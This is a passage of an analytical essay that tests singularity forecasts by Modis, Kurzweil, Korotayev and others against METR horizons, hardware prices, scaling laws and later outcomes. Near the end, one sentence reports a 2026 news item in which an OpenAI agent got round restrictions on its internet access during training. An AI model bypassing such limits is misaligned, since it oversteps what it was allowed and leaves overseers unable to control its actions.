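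*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the horizon data and found that they matched the past about equally well. They disagreed widely about when an AI would have a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person a month, or 125 years:

| Growth of AI ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
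| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The same analysis included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the one assumed at the start. METR's series is far better defined than the milestone lists, so this result is a reason for caution about the singularity dates that Korotayev and others got from those lists.

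A bend can also come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AIs. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's underlying ability improved steadily, its horizon would still rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and then slow down.

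The longest tasks matter most for detecting a bend, but their lengths are also the least certain. Commenting on the four-curve analysis, a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and the other times were estimates. In a note by METR (2026), one of the main contributors to METR's original paper also warned that people overstate the precision of the horizons.

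### What else can justify a ceiling?

When Modis suggested to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic, Marchetti replied, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Besides a good fit, Modis wants to see something that can multiply and that competes for a limited resource. He accepts a good fit alone if the data cover a large part of the S-curve, but a series that is still rising exponentially can't meet that condition.

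Outside knowledge can make up for the weakness of early data, as it does in forecasting epidemics. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and a census gives that number in advance. Early cases show how fast the disease spreads. If each infected person initially infects three others, and people mix at random, the number of new infections starts to fall once about two-thirds of the population is immune. The forecast works because the ceiling comes from the census and the early data are needed only for the speed of growth, which Wagenvoort found they can supply reliably.

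There is no comparable number for AI. Money, electricity and training data are limited, but nobody has established what time horizon those limits would allow. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters who study these inputs think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years. Ge and colleagues argue that larger base models had become too expensive, which is a plausible cause of a slowdown. But they estimated the dates of both bends from the same horizon data. An independent measurement of falling returns to model size or reasoning training would be stronger evidence.

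Engineers can calculate a technology's ceiling if they understand the technology well enough. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each replacing one that had reached its limit, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the last engine's limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor. A new technology therefore does not always take over when an old one reaches its limit, and a ceiling can depend on what people will pay for as well as on physics.

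A forecast can also become more credible by predicting data that its author didn't use. Modis fitted a ceiling to American AIDS deaths using data up to 1988, and later figures confirmed it. This was a good test because the later data included the levelling off. If growth had continued throughout the test period, curves with many different ceilings could have fitted the data.

By this standard, METR's original exponential also did poorly, though it erred in the opposite direction from the sigmoid. With a doubling time of seven months, horizons should have grown about 2.4-fold in the nine months after the paper, but according to METR they grew about sixfold. Nguyen and Fithian also tested their estimates on held-back data, but they held back tasks rather than later AI models. Their test shows how well a curve predicts an AI's success on a new task, not how good future AIs will be, and their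 statistical models don't use release dates.

For people without a model of the process, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the trend is counted from 2019, AI progress would continue at its present pace for another seven years, with a 22 percent chance of stopping within two. The rule assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its duration. Its forecast also depends on the starting date, which Astral Codex Ten admits is somewhat arbitrary. In May 2026, someone counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024 would have expected less than two more years.

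## How have the dated forecasts fared so far?

Many of the years that Modis and Kurzweil named have now passed. The milestone forecasts allow the most direct comparison. After the Internet in 1995, Modis's exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while his logistic curve put the next one in 2033.

In his 2012 chapter, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the first forecast milestone. In a 2020 update, he wrote that three were due by then and none had appeared. In a paper from a symposium in Prague a year later, he counted five missing milestones. There had been many small ones, he wrote, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He took the missing milestones as support for the logistic curve.

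Modis also suggested what might happen on the dates given by his logistic curve. For 2033 he proposed a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. For 2078 he proposed teleportation or the creation of life. He added that some scientists might instead choose the two future events on Paul Boyer's list, the devastation of other species and the disappearance of humans.

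In 2025 Modis said that a new milestone had arrived after all. He dated AI to 2023 and ranked it with the Internet, the transistor and the printing press. The exponential curve had put the first milestone after 1995 in 2009, and the logistic curve had put it in 2033, so Modis's date is 14 years later than the exponential forecast and 10 years earlier than the logistic one.

The logistic curve was closer than the exponential, which predicted four more milestones by 2021. By Modis's count the exponential failed badly, as he had said it would. Korotayev's hyperbola does little better, since it implied three new milestones by about 2024.

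But the logistic also failed, in a way that bears on its main claim. The curve Modis fitted in 2002 peaks at a change of 0.0266 per milestone, so no gap on it can be shorter than about 38 years. A gap of 28 years puts the pace of change well above the supposed maximum. The last two gaps were 45 and 28 years, so the pace rose by 60 percent, while the curve allowed less than 20 percent.

### Who decides what counts?

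These results depend on Modis's judgement of what belongs on the list. If he had included the smartphone, dated to 2007, the gap after the Internet would be 12 years, close to the 14 the exponential predicted, and the next gap, up to AI, would be 16. There would still be fewer milestones than the exponential predicted, but the list would no longer support the claim that change has slowed since 1995.

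Modis's treatment of social media shows how flexible his list of milestones is. In 2012 he used Facebook as an example of how people may overrate recent events, but the latest milestone on the 2025 list is "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media".

The dates are also flexible, because Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects significantly, a reasonable criterion but one that is hard to apply precisely. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, the gap would be 17 years, which is closer to the exponential forecast than to the logistic one.

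Modis replies that people recognise the greatest milestones at once, and gives the Internet and AI as examples. That may be true of AI, but he did not state a rule in advance for what would count as a milestone. He treated the absence of milestones up to 2021 as confirmation that complexity was near its peak. When one came ten years early, he wrote that the same conclusion "seems now to be reinforced". It is hard to see what list of milestones would have counted against his conclusion.

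### The refit of 2025

Modis then fitted the bell-shaped logistic life cycle again, but only to human history. He kept three of the original lists (Sagan's, Boyer's and his own, for which he now shares credit with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz) and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked himself. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two of them, John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe, suggested one or two additions each, as did a physicist and a chemical engineer.

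This gave 128 entries, which he grouped into 14 clusters. He made one fit to all the entries and another to the 56 "major" ones, meaning events that appear at least twice in the data. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses the second fit, which has these constants:

α = 0.8119, M = 0.1849, x₀ = 13.71, R² = 0.980

The table shows his milestones with the gaps between them. The last column gives the gaps that follow from the fitted constants.

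| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next | Years to the next, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 202,000 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 90,000 |
| 3 | Earliest burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | Earliest rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 17,700 |
| 5 | First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | 4,620 | 7,900 |
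| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 3,500 |
| 7 | Buddha, democracy, city-states | 2,536 | 1,121 | 1,560 |
| 8 | Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 700 |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 318 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 149 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, car, aeroplane | 97 | 46 | 74 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 42 |
| 13 | Internet, human genome | 5 | 28 | 29 |
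| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 | unknown | 27 |

The curve fits the last two known gaps well but is far off for modern physics, where it gives 74 years instead of 46. R-squared is still high despite this error because it depends mostly on the few largest values, the largest of which is the change that the Internet brought.

The Internet scores 1/28, or 0.036, because Modis dated AI 28 years after it. This score is the highest point in the fit and depends on the date of AI, so the close match at the end isn't a successful prediction of when AI would arrive. AI has no score yet, and the first real test of the new curve is the milestone after AI.

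The date of that milestone comes from the height of the curve at x = 14:

0.1849 × 0.8119 / [(1 + e^(−0.235))(1 + e^(0.235))] ≈ 0.150 / 4.06 ≈ 0.037

1 / 0.037 ≈ 27 years, and 2023 + 27 = 2050

Modis lists a slightly lower value, 0.0363, which gives the same year. He expects this milestone to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Two of these were in the cluster he had earlier proposed for 2033.

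The refit moves the whole future forward:

| Milestone | Forecast of 2012 | Refit, 56 major entries | Refit, all 128 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First after the Internet | 2033 | 2023 (AI, used in the fit) | 2023 (AI, used in the fit) |
| Second | 2078 | 2050 | 2052 |
| Third | 2146 | 2085 | 2092 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2142 | 2163 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2251 | 2310 |

One extra milestone brought the third date forward by about sixty years, which shows how little the original list had constrained it.

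### The peak moved with the calendar

Modis says that the new results largely agree with those of 2002, because both put the present at the top of the curve. In calendar years they disagree. The old midpoint was 89 percent of the way from milestone 27, in 1950, to milestone 28, in 1995. The new one is 71 percent of the way from the Internet to AI:

1950 + 0.89 × 45 ≈ 1990

1995 + 0.71 × 28 ≈ 2015

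The estimated date of fastest change moved from 1990 to 2015 between papers published 23 years apart. In both, that date is about a decade before publication. If change had peaked in 1990, more data should have confirmed that date. The new curve also peaks about 40 percent higher than the old one.

The new list still contains some evidence of a slowdown. On the rising side of the fitted curve, each gap is about 44 percent as long as the one before. If the 103-year gap after the industrial revolution had kept shrinking at that rate, the next three would have been about 46, 20 and 9 years. They were 46, 46 and 28. But the gaps stopped shrinking between the transistor and the Internet, an interval Modis had already included in 2002. The only interval added since then is shorter than any before it.

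On the new curve, the shortest possible gap between milestones is just under 27 years. Any milestone that Modis recognises much before 2050 would break this limit too, and refitting the curve would probably move the peak forward again.

Modis has become more cautious about what the curve shows. In 2026 he called the milestones a "heuristic indicator", said complexity "may be" at its peak, and left open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. He still repeated the 2050 forecast.

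### How good were Modis's ceilings?

The 2012 chapter also forecasts quantities that statisticians and engineers measure, so the outcomes don't depend on anyone's list of milestones. Modis used these forecasts to argue that the trends behind the Singularity were already coming to an end.

Modis's clearest miss was his forecast of Internet use. He wrote that the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to grow from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. In 2025, the International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 6 billion people, nearly three-quarters of the world, were online. The share is above 90 percent in both the United States and the EU, which implies about 70 percent in the rest of the world.

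Modis expected Africa, China and India to gain many more users, but only after about a decade of slow growth while they built the infrastructure. Instead, the worldwide share rose from about a third in 2012 to about two-thirds in 2022.

Modis's forecast for microchips also failed. He accepted Gordon Moore's estimate that chipmakers would manage three more generations, and concluded that the number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold and level off by the late 2020s. The newest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, released in 2023, has 92 billion. The chips differ in design, and the M3 Max includes a large graphics processor, but a thirtyfold increase in eleven years means a doubling about every 2.2 years, only slightly slower than Moore's law.

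Modis found that a logistic curve fitted inflation-adjusted American output about three times better than an exponential, by his chi-squared measure. The curve was close to its midpoint, so he forecast that growth would slow progressively from 2013 onward. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, output grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with about 2 percent in the eleven years before. The earlier period includes the financial crisis. American growth has been slower in this century than in the decades after 1945, so the long slowdown Modis saw is real, but it has not become steeper since 2013. A logistic is also nearly straight around its midpoint, so a decade of data can't rule his curve out.

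World population has stayed much closer to Modis's forecast. His fit to data since 1900 had a ceiling below 10 billion, and the 2025 paper projects 9.0 billion people in 2040. The population was 8.3 billion in October 2026, so it would have to grow by about 50 million a year to reach that number. It has recently grown by about 70 million a year, but growth is slowing. The US Census Bureau's projection of 9.17 billion looks a little more likely. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion, so Modis's ceiling may be slightly too low.

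Modis's best forecast was about AIDS, which accounted for a growing share of American deaths every year in the late 1980s. Some people feared it threatened the survival of the species. Modis fitted a logistic curve to data up to 1988 and forecast that the share would level off at 2.3 percent in the late 1990s. The share stayed close to his curve over the following years and had essentially stopped growing by 1995. Deaths then fell sharply as effective drugs came into use, so nobody knows how long the plateau would have lasted without them.

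By 1988 the disease had already reached more than a third of the ceiling Modis fitted, roughly the level at which fitted ceilings became reliable in Wagenvoort's simulations. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on Modis's explanation for the ceiling, a "subconscious collective concern" through which society protects itself.

The idea that society regulates itself did badly in another of Modis's examples. He pointed out that road deaths in the United States had stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year since the 1920s, despite huge changes in cars, roads and laws, and took this as a level that society maintains. The rate has since fallen to about 12. He attributes the decline after 1980 to people flying instead of driving, but Americans now drive about twice as many miles as in 1980, so safer cars and roads are a better explanation.

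| Forecast in the 2012 chapter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internet users in the US: ceiling of 72% | Above 90% |
| Internet users in the EU: about 67% | Above 90% |
| Internet users elsewhere: ceiling of 33% | About 70% in 2025 |
| Transistors per processor: less than 8 times the 2012 level | About 30 times by 2023 |
| US output: growth slows progressively from 2013 | No further slowdown by 2024 |
| World population: ceiling below 10 billion | 8.3 billion; UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion |
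| AIDS: 2.3% of US deaths | Close to the forecast until drugs reduced deaths |

The forecasts that clearly failed all underestimated growth. Fitted ceilings tend to be too low, which may explain some of this, but in computing Modis chose the limit himself by fixing the date when growth would end and drawing the curve to match. His argument that there were no exponentials, only S-curves, may still be true in the long run, but it was little help in deciding when growth would stop.

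### Kurzweil's computing curve after 2010

Kurzweil's forecasts for hardware erred in the opposite direction. Comparing them with machines that people could buy requires a choice about what counts as a calculation. The next table uses single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic and divides a graphics card's peak speed by its launch price. It does not adjust for inflation or include the cost of the rest of the computer. The forecasts come from the double exponential that Kurzweil published in 2001.

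| Year | Nvidia graphics card | Launch price | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GTX 580 | $499 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3 times higher |
| 2017 | GTX 1080 Ti | $699 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 8 times lower |
| 2020 | RTX 3080 | $699 | 4.3 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 27 times lower |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 | about 1,000 times lower |

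In 2010 the value from Kurzweil's formula was too low for this kind of hardware. Its later values were far too high, because the formula required doubling times below one year while the actual ones got longer. For 2026 it gives 1.1 × 10^17, more than twice its value for 2025. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would reduce the shortfall by less than a factor of two. Cheaper cards offer somewhat better value for money than the RTX 5090, but using them would not close the gap either.

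The gap is smaller under a more generous definition of a calculation. Neural networks can run on much less precise numbers, and recent chips have circuits designed for them. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the RTX 5090, using four-bit numbers and a technique that skips some of the zeros. That is 1.7 × 10^15 per $1,000, or one-thirtieth of the formula's value. Kurzweil assumed from the start that machines would use a simpler kind of calculation suited to neural networks, so this comparison is arguably closer to what he meant.

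The choice of precision also explains much of the disagreement about doubling times. From the GTX 580 to the RTX 5090, single-precision price-performance doubled about every three and a half years. Counting four-bit operations for the RTX 5090 shortens the doubling time to about 19 months, close to the 16 months implied by Kurzweil's latest book. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI analysed 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, keeping the precision fixed, and found a doubling time of about two and a half years. The fast estimates therefore include a gain from using lower-precision numbers, which designers can't repeat many times because four bits leave little room for further cuts.

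Kurzweil had made an even bolder forecast in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would perform 20,000 trillion calculations per second, his estimate at the time for a human brain. A critical blog post, *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and concludes that he was off by a factor of about 1,000. The iMac is a poor comparison because much of its price pays for things other than speed, but even $6,000 worth of the 2017 graphics card in the table falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 200.

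Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. In 2005 he expected them to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. This forecast depended less on falling prices, because governments and companies can reach a given speed by building bigger machines.

### How did his other predictions do?

The same 1999 book describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, so readers can check Kurzweil's judgement on much more than hardware. Grading his own predictions for 2009, he counted 102 out of 108 (94 percent) as correct in one tally and 127 out of 147 (86 percent) in another.

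Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported a much lower score for the predictions for 2009. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers did so directly, and a second group took part through the website Youtopia. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

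| Predictions for | Judged by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86–94% | 6–14% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The remaining judgements were "cannot decide". For 2019, more than half of all judgements were plain "false", and only 12 percent were plain "true".

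Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The first half is harder to support than the second, because nobody knows how an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Some predictions were also much easier than others. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave a score of 50 percent even though the second prediction was trivial.

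Vague wording also accounts for part of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and everyone else's. A statement that something "is" in use could mean that it exists somewhere or that most people have it, and he chose the more favourable reading. But vague wording can't explain the decline from 2009 to 2019, since Armstrong used much the same method both times.

Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was physically present. Every volunteer who rated this prediction rejected it. The volunteers gave him the most credit for predicting that an underclass would persist and that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a political issue.

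A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, including a switch from silicon to carbon-nanotube chips, but that his software forecasts were often good. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become useful in the few years before 2019, and neural networks were in wide use. Few experts would have expected that in 1999, and Kurzweil had no software curve to extend.

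*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book among five case studies of forecasts and arguments about AI. The book is useful as a case study partly because Kurzweil attached dates to so many specific claims, which few other forecasters have done.

### Where the 2029 forecast stands

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is for machines that match people, but Modis cites it as an intuitive forecast of when AI would "show up". Modis's own forecast of 2033 was for when AI would begin to affect society strongly, which he dates to 2023. That makes his forecast ten years too late. Kurzweil's would be six years too late if it were for the same event.

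Whether a machine has passed the Turing test depends on the rules. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73 percent of the time. By that standard, a machine passed four years before Kurzweil's forecast date of 2029. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires three judges to interview each candidate for two hours, which gives them far more chances to find mistakes. The bet runs until the end of 2029.

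As of October 2026, no machine meets his broader standard of being able to do everything any human can do. For example, none can do all the physical work that people do. But measures of AI's abilities, such as METR's time horizons and Epoch's index, have risen quickly, and three years remain.

Kurzweil expected computers to be able to simulate an entire brain by 2025, according to the Computerwoche timeline, as a step toward human-level AI. This has not happened. By 2025, neuroscientists had mapped every connection in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but had not done so for any mammal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. AI companies made progress without such a map by training their systems on many thousands of expensive chips at once, rather than waiting for $1,000 to buy the computing power Kurzweil had forecast. By his original figures, he was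 wrong about the price of the hardware, though he could still be right that human-level AI will arrive by 2029.

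## Does a curve of milestones or computing power say when machines will surpass people?

Neither kind of curve alone can forecast machine intelligence. A milestone curve can at most predict that something important will happen around a certain year, not what it will be. A computing curve predicts how much hardware a given sum will buy, so a forecaster also needs a premise that links hardware to intelligence.

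### What a milestone fit leaves open

Modis's fit uses only the dates of past milestones, so it gives a date for the next one without identifying what it will be. If he had swapped the labels on the Big Bang (15.5 billion years ago) and the Internet (1995), the fitted constants would be the same and the next milestone would still be due in 2033. His table of future milestones gives a year and an amount of change for each one, and the AI, robots and Mars mission he associated with 2033 were guesses. Korotayev's singularity date of 2029 would also stay the same if every recent milestone were a medical discovery.

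Forecasting from the labels instead could be misleading. The transistor, the Internet and AI all process or transmit information, so perhaps the next milestone will too. But a forecaster using the same method in the 1950s might well have predicted that the next milestone would involve nuclear power.

Modis could get a curve only by assuming that all milestones are equally important. Under that assumption, the arrival of machines that surpass people would matter no more than the Internet. Kurzweil expects their arrival to be a rupture in human history, and if he is right, the assumption does not hold for that event.

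### Hardware without software

Kurzweil's dates depend on the computing curve, so the premise about intelligence matters more for him. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's 1999 book in The New York Review of Books, asked why more computing power should produce more intelligence. Kurzweil doesn't claim that computing power does this by itself. In a talk on the website Edge, he acknowledged that software was the more controversial part of his forecast, and that without it a machine would be just "an extremely fast calculator".

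IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer passed 10^14 calculations per second in 2005. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs no more than that. If he is right, the best-funded laboratories have had enough hardware to run a human-level mind since 2005 but have lacked the software.

They may also have lacked the hardware to create such software, because training a neural network takes far more computing than running it. A brain that performs 10^15 calculations per second does about 10^24 in its first thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations, 500 times as many, to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Grok 4 still can't do everything a thirty-year-old can, so either the brain estimate is too low or today's AI systems learn much less efficiently than people.

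Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used training computation as the link to intelligence in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution.) Her comparisons included the calculations in a human lifetime up to adulthood, about 10^24, and all the calculations that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. Crossing the gap of 17 powers of ten between them would take 24 years at fivefold growth a year, or 75 years at Kurzweil's recent doubling time of 16 months. Cotra's median date for TAI was around 2050, and she moved it to about 2040 two years later. Her method is more careful than comparing a $1,000 computer with a brain, but the forecast still depends more on the choice of comparison than on any detail of the computing curve.

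### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's software premise in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011). They argued that science runs into a "complexity brake": the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

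AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument premise by premise. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that brain science advances irregularly and would have to speed up enormously. Copying a brain requires knowing how its scanned parts behave, and little is known about that either. AI research seemed far from the goal, wasn't improving exponentially, and faced its own complexity brake.

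AI Impacts concludes that the article offers too little evidence to judge the claims about speed. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, the work could still take 34 years or less. Measurements of both the speed and the distance are needed to show that it will take longer, and Kurzweil would need the same measurements to show that it will be finished in time.

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen didn't seem to have read his 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. The complaint has some basis, because the book has a long chapter answering critics. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a partial reprint of that chapter, lists separate sections on software and on the complexity of the brain. But Kurzweil's answer there was largely his plan to reverse-engineer the brain, and Allen and Greaves disputed the plan's premise that knowledge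 of the brain was growing exponentially.

Kurzweil's stronger argument was that the brain's basic design can't be as complicated as the finished brain, because it has to fit in the genome, which he said takes up only about 50 million bytes once compressed. That is a good point, although a short design can still be hard to work out, and it doesn't include anything the brain learns. Language models are a more recent example of this difference. The program that defines a model's network is short, while OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion numerical settings learned in training. Kurzweil was right that a compact design can lead to complicated abilities, but Allen and Greaves were also right that the result is hard to understand, since researchers still can't explain most of what such networks do.

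Kurzweil also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism". In the passage Innovation Toronto quotes, he says scientists struggle with the problems of the next generation of technology, so when someone describes the tenth generation "their eyes glaze over". This may explain why some experts are too cautious, but it isn't evidence that the tenth generation will arrive on time.

The futurist Lincoln Cannon (2011) gives a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system they don't understand. Researchers have tried this on small brains, with mixed results. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated a fruit fly's brain from its wiring, using the same simple rule for every neuron, and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which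 trigger feeding. But biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

Copying a human brain also seems a long way off. The largest complete map grew from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 140,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would map the 86 billion neurons of a human brain shortly after 2100. A trend based on two points is unreliable, and scanning has become much faster recently, but progress would have to accelerate very sharply for Kurzweil to get a copy by 2029.

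Allen and Greaves gave their quickest dismissal to building an equivalent of the human brain from scratch, but that approach has worked best. Within a year of their article, neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. AI systems now write software and pass professional exams, although no one has a detailed theory of human cognition. The complexity brake may well slow brain science, but engineers have made machines more capable anyway. It is still unclear whether machines will reach human level by 2045, so the article's main conclusion remains untested.

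Kurzweil didn't clearly foresee this route either. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closer. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), he described Kurzweil's brain-based scenario as one plausible future among several, and suggested that the first human-level AI might be unlike a human and develop in virtual worlds. Today's leading systems are unlike human minds in many ways, but they learned mostly from text.

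### Would anyone want that much speed, and is thinking enough?

Modis's objections in his 2012 chapter would apply even if the software existed. The first is that people will stop wanting faster computers, as they stopped wanting faster cars. There is no sign of this so far. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that these four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 percent in one year, from $410 billion. Not all of this goes on computers, and investors may come to regret it. The comparison with cars is also doubtful, because a driver has little use for 500 kilometres per hour on an ordinary road, while a company can use extra computing to serve more customers, run longer calculations or train a better model.

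Modis also argues that faster calculation would let machines compete only with our "cerebral intelligence", not with the physical intelligence that lets people grow, heal, reproduce and fight disease. He points out that scientists know little about this physical intelligence. As examples, he writes that the nervous system of the gut has more capacity for memory than the spinal cord, and that a mouse can function to an impressive extent without a brain.

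He then tries to show that machines couldn't acquire this knowledge. If people had it, they would either not give machines the power to overtake them or build in safeguards. If machines had to discover it themselves, they would need bodies that could move, gather materials and do experiments. They would already need the knowledge to build such bodies.

The second half of this argument doesn't work. A robot doesn't need to heal like an animal, because a technician or another robot can replace its broken parts. It can also study biology without knowing any beforehand, as people did. A machine with no body can ask people to do the experiments. The first half depends on developers being willing and able to keep machines within limits, and recent evidence casts doubt on that. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, as the Press Trust of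 India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Modis adds that faster thinking alone wouldn't achieve much, since the most intelligent people are generally not the richest, happiest or most powerful. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a single quantity. But the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap Kurzweil forecasts between machines and people, and an intelligent machine, unlike a person, could be run as a thousand copies.

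How much the body matters depends on how "surpassing people" is defined. Robots still lag far behind people at physical work, so Modis's objection somewhat weakens the 2029 forecast when judged by Kurzweil's broader standard. The objection barely affects a forecast that machines will surpass people at mathematics or programming.

### What drove progress after 2020?

Kurzweil's general idea that more computing leads to more capable machines has held up well. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how well models of different sizes predict the next piece of a text. With L for the average prediction error and C for the computation used in training, they found that under good conditions

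L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore reduced the error by about 11 percent. The relationship held over many powers of ten, and developers used it to justify much larger models. It comes closest to supplying the missing connection between hardware and intelligence, but it predicts only a model's error in guessing text, not which abilities the model will have at a given error or what error corresponds to a human mind.

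Software also matters at any given level of computing power. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, used about the same amount of computation to train two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, so they would be at about the same point on a chart of computing power. Chinchilla had only a quarter as many adjustable settings but learned from more than four times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports that Chinchilla correctly answered 67.5 percent of the questions in a broad set of exams, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

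The computation that developers use for training has also grown much faster than Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. The computing that a fixed sum buys grows about 1.3-fold a year if it doubles every two and a half years, the figure Epoch AI found for graphics processors at fixed precision, or 1.7-fold if it doubles every 16 months, as Kurzweil's latest figures imply. Developers got the rest of the growth by buying more chips and running them longer. A training run for a leading model cost a few million dollars in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's cost about $490 million.

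Better algorithms come on top of this. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. That is equivalent to 2.8 times as much computing every year. Multiplying the factors together gives about 14-fold growth a year in "effective" computation, and one can use logarithms to divide the growth among its sources:

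| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing (Kurzweil's curve) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 10 to 20% |
| More spending and longer training | 3.0 to 3.8 | 40 to 50% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | about 40% |

The shares are rough because the factors affect one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the algorithmic gains came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. Better algorithms would therefore have achieved less without higher spending.

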